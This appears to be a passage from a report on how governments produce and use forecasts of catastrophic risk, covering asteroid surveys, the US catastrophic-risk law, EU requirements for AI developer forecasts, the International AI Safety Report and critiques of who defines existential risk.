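One objection to forecasts is that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is often true, but the difference matters when an official's threshold for acting lies between the two figures. Forecasters could address this by first finding out the threshold, then reporting whether their estimate is above or below it.

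Britain started its own tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported that in the tournament's first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts on subjects such as Taiwan, Arctic ice and Covid. Only about 200 took part regularly. The results aren't public, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, so nobody outside government can tell how accurate the forecasts are or whether ministers see them. The tournament's joint questions with an American platform, on AI, biofuels and the internet, stayed open until the start of 2024, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *INFER x Cosmic Bazaar Collaboration*.

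Governments have mostly adopted trend scanning and scenario writing, the forecasting methods with the least evidence behind them. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, fp21's review of over 100 books and articles, found robust evidence that trained forecasters and statistical models improve accuracy, but little evidence about whether scanning and scenarios work. It treats this lack of evidence as a reason for caution, since hardly anyone has tried to measure the benefits. Scenarios may also help by showing which plans would fail, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure.

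### Forecasts required by law

An agency can't easily drop a forecast that a law requires. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed by Congress in December 2022 and now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on catastrophic and existential risk every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, separate estimates for particular threats where feasible and credible, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. The act defines existential risk as human extinction only. It defines global catastrophic risk as events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization", but sets no minimum death toll, so two experts could expect the same events and still give very different estimates.

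RAND researchers wrote the first assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). They concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably rise further over the next decade. They gave figures for risks with a physical record.

| Hazard | Assessment | Rough chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | One supereruption every 15,000 years | 0.2% |
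| Asteroid about 300 m across | One impact every 100,000 years | 0.03% |
| Asteroid about 3 km across | One impact every 10 million years | 0.0003% |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Not given |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Not given |

The last column multiplies the yearly rates by 30. The summary contains no estimate of the total risk, although the act asks for one. Estimates of the probability of nuclear war ranged from negligible to 80%, so a total would have had little meaning, and leaving it out was more honest than inventing a figure. But the act was meant to help Congress compare dangers, and the hazards without figures are the ones the XPT's forecasters considered most likely to kill on a large scale.

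The table also shows that governments can't set priorities by likelihood alone. A supereruption is hundreds of times more likely than an impact by a 3 km asteroid, but Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent a supereruption, while engineers could try to deflect the asteroid.

Willis and colleagues recommend that governments develop plans once an assessment has adequate evidence, and adapt their planning where the uncertainty can't be resolved. A cautious department could use the first recommendation to postpone work on AI indefinitely. The next report isn't due until December 2033, which also encourages delay.

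The European Union asks companies that build AI for forecasts. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter define tiers of risk, for example by how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and joint forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions.

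This gives regulators forecasts from the people who know most about the next models, in time to prepare. But each company defines its own tiers, so it also sets the resolution criteria for its own forecast. The code also doesn't require companies to publish their estimates in full, so outsiders can't score them. The EU's AI Office could score them privately by keeping every estimate and comparing it with the date the company reported crossing the tier. If a company's models repeatedly reached tiers a year earlier than it had forecast, the company would then have to explain why its next forecast should be trusted.

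### The search for asteroids

Governments have come closest to using a catastrophe forecast well with asteroids. In 1980 a team led by Luis and Walter Alvarez published evidence that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. Congress later asked NASA to study the danger, and a 1992 report recommended a survey of the sky. Two years later astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave marks as large as the Earth, which made the danger much easier to explain to politicians. In 1998 NASA set itself the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across within ten years. It took a little longer, but by 2011 NASA estimated that it had passed 90%.

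The survey lowered the estimate of the risk by showing where the asteroids are headed. If asteroids of this size hit the Earth once every 500,000 years on average, the chance of an impact per century is 1 in 5,000. Astronomers have now found about 95% of them, and none is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The remaining risk comes from the 5% not yet found, so the chance falls to about 5% of 1 in 5,000, or 1 in 100,000.

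In 2005, Congress set a harder target, requiring NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 m across by the end of 2020. NASA had found well under half by then, a failure that was at least visible because the law set a number and a date. NASA fell short partly because for years Congress gave it little extra money for the search.

The system was tested publicly in early 2025, when astronomers put the chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in December 2032 at over 1%. The asteroid was perhaps 40 to 90 m across, large enough to destroy a city. Passing 1% triggered a warning under rules agreed years before, so nobody had to decide at the time whether the risk was high enough to issue one. The estimate rose to about 3% in February and fell to almost zero within days.

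A correct estimate will often rise and then fall like this, though some people took it as a sign that the astronomers had blundered. Suppose the asteroid could pass anywhere within a band 100 times as wide as the Earth, and the Earth lies inside it. The chance of a hit is about 1%. Better observations narrow the band to 33 Earth widths, and if the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3%. The next observations narrow the band until it no longer includes the Earth, and the chance falls to zero. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's terms, the evidence was reliable and the experts agreed, but new information was bound to change the figure greatly. Explaining this in a briefing would have prepared the public for both the rise and the fall.

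Asteroids are an unusually easy case. They leave craters to count and follow paths that physicists can calculate, one agency is responsible for finding them, and nobody makes money from them. A survey also directly settles whether each asteroid it finds is on course for the Earth. For AI and engineered diseases, nobody has an equivalent of the telescope, and the people who create the hazard can respond to what governments do. Work on these risks can still follow the same order, starting with an estimate good enough to justify a search, then setting a measurable target for the search, and then making a new estimate based on what it found.

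### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to a shared official assessment of AI. It grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, work on it with an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations. The second full edition, published in February 2026, reviews evidence on what AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations. The United States supported the first edition but not the second.

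Bengio's team describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts before the evidence is clear may impose useless or harmful rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected against a sudden danger. Collingridge described a similar problem in 1980, though he mainly worried that a technology would become too entrenched to control. Bengio's team adds that AI may improve faster than researchers can study it. Agreeing on warning signs in advance can ease the dilemma. So can requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, because missing evidence then delays the company instead of the regulator.

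The report sets out several paths for AI progress to 2030, including a slowdown and a sharp acceleration, similar to the OECD's scenarios. It gives no overall probability of catastrophe. It also extrapolates the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, which suggested that by 2030 AI could do software tasks that take a person several days. In November 2026, METR measured AI completing tasks that take a person a working week, though with only a 50% success rate. A yearly review can therefore be badly out of date before the next edition, and Bengio's team has begun to publish shorter updates in between.

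### Cited forecasts and changed decisions

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to build AI ends in disaster. Asked whether the United States might have to pause, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. Two months later the administration published a plan to speed up AI development, and nothing in it suggests that the forecast slowed anything down. Vance may even have concluded that losing the race was the greater danger, which is the opposite of the scenario's intended lesson.

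In the same month Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in a speech about the EU's budget that AI had once seemed likely to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that the Commission now expected this the following year. When researchers asked for the evidence, the Commission relied heavily on statements by the heads of AI companies, who gain from such expectations. "Approach human reasoning" is also too vague to check. She used the forecast to argue for a more flexible budget, which the Commission had other reasons to want, so the forecast was probably more a justification for the decision than a cause of it.

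Showing that a forecast changed a decision requires a record of what officials planned before they saw it, such as a draft budget or a previous deadline. President Trump's order on encryption looks more promising by this standard, because it brought forward an existing deadline of 2035. The new dates fit the quantum survey's figures, but agencies had other reasons to hurry, including new research and pressure from security officials, so this match doesn't show that the survey had any influence. For the asteroid programme, by contrast, records show that the estimate came first, followed by the target and then the money.

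Governments could trace the influence of forecasts more easily, with almost no extra work, if whoever submits a proposal to a minister stated the forecast it relies on and the figure at which the recommendation would change. Samotin and colleagues asked officials about a similar rule, which would require analysts to mention any relevant crowd forecast and explain why they disagreed with it. Sixty per cent were in favour. Opponents feared that analysts would treat the rule as a formality. That is a real danger, but even a perfunctory answer would leave a record that somebody could check later.

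### Why good warnings fail

A politician who ignores the risk of a rare disaster will usually escape blame. The British register's figure of 5–25% for a pandemic means a 75–95% chance that a five-year parliament passes without one. Ministers will therefore probably look prudent if they cut the stockpile of masks and wasteful if they restore it. *Managing global catastrophic risks*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), also lists poor risk management, a lack of technical expertise and a failure of imagination as reasons why civil services handle such dangers badly.

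According to the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), each risk in that year's assessment belonged to a department or other public body, which had to estimate its likelihood and impact. This ensures that somebody does the work, but a department may hesitate to give a high score to a danger it is supposed to have under control. A risk that cuts across departments, as AI does, can also end up with no department responsible for it. One American official told Samotin and colleagues that nobody takes responsibility for something when everyone shares it.

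Expertise can also be an obstacle. In one experiment reviewed by fp21, researchers gave forecasters good advice from an algorithm, but those with national security experience were more likely to ignore it and ended up less accurate than the amateurs. Many of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed thought future projects would need a senior champion, such as someone who reads intelligence reports and insists on seeing the crowd forecast. They may be right, but a project that depends on one person's support will end when that person leaves.

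It can also be hard to show that a successful warning was right, because the harm it predicted doesn't happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of a major outage if the government does nothing. The government acts, which cuts the chance to 5%, and no outage happens. If someone then scores the original forecast, it gets a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better, against 0.0025 for a rival who said 5%, and the forecaster looks like an alarmist. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that couldn't handle the new date. Little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated. The best evidence comes from countries such as Italy that did much less and also had few problems, which suggests that at least some of the money was wasted.

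Forecasters can protect themselves by giving two conditional forecasts in advance, one if the government acts and one if it doesn't, so that readers score the forecast that matches what the government did.

### Who decides what counts as a risk

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a more basic criticism in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, arguing that a small group, unrepresentative of humanity, has defined existential risk according to its own values. In the field's early work, a future in which people live well but never develop advanced technology could count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have failed to reach its potential. Someone who doesn't share that ambition wouldn't see this as a catastrophe. A government that adopts the definition also adopts the values behind it, often without noticing. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately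 from any particular view of the ideal future and to depend less on a few funders. They also wanted a much wider public to deliberate about which risks matter and what to give up to avoid them.

The XPT supports part of this complaint, because an unusually large share of its experts had links to the effective altruism movement.

One reply is that the definition matters less than Cremer and Kemp suggest, because nearly every moral view counts human extinction or the death of 10% of humanity as terrible. The American act avoids the problem by defining existential risk as extinction alone, and Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more relies on the ordinary value of present lives. Another reply is that specialists assess most technical dangers, such as an asteroid's path, without consulting a representative sample of the public. Wider participation may also make the estimates worse. On the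 XPT's short-run questions, educated members of the public were far less accurate than the experts or the superforecasters.

These replies apply to probabilities but not to priorities. Skill at estimating the chance of a pandemic doesn't entitle anyone to decide how many schools are worth closing to prevent one. A government could ask a citizens' assembly which losses should count as catastrophic and how much people would pay to avoid them, then ask forecasters with a good record how likely those losses are.

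Public control also lets officials suppress forecasts they dislike, as the end of *Global Trends* shows. Gabbard, who answered to an elected president, stopped a forecast partly because it conflicted with his priorities. Voters can reasonably expect their representatives to decide what to do about a risk, but to judge those decisions they need to see the forecasts, including those the representatives would rather not have received. A law could require the forecasting office to publish its work on a fixed date, whether or not the government agrees with it.
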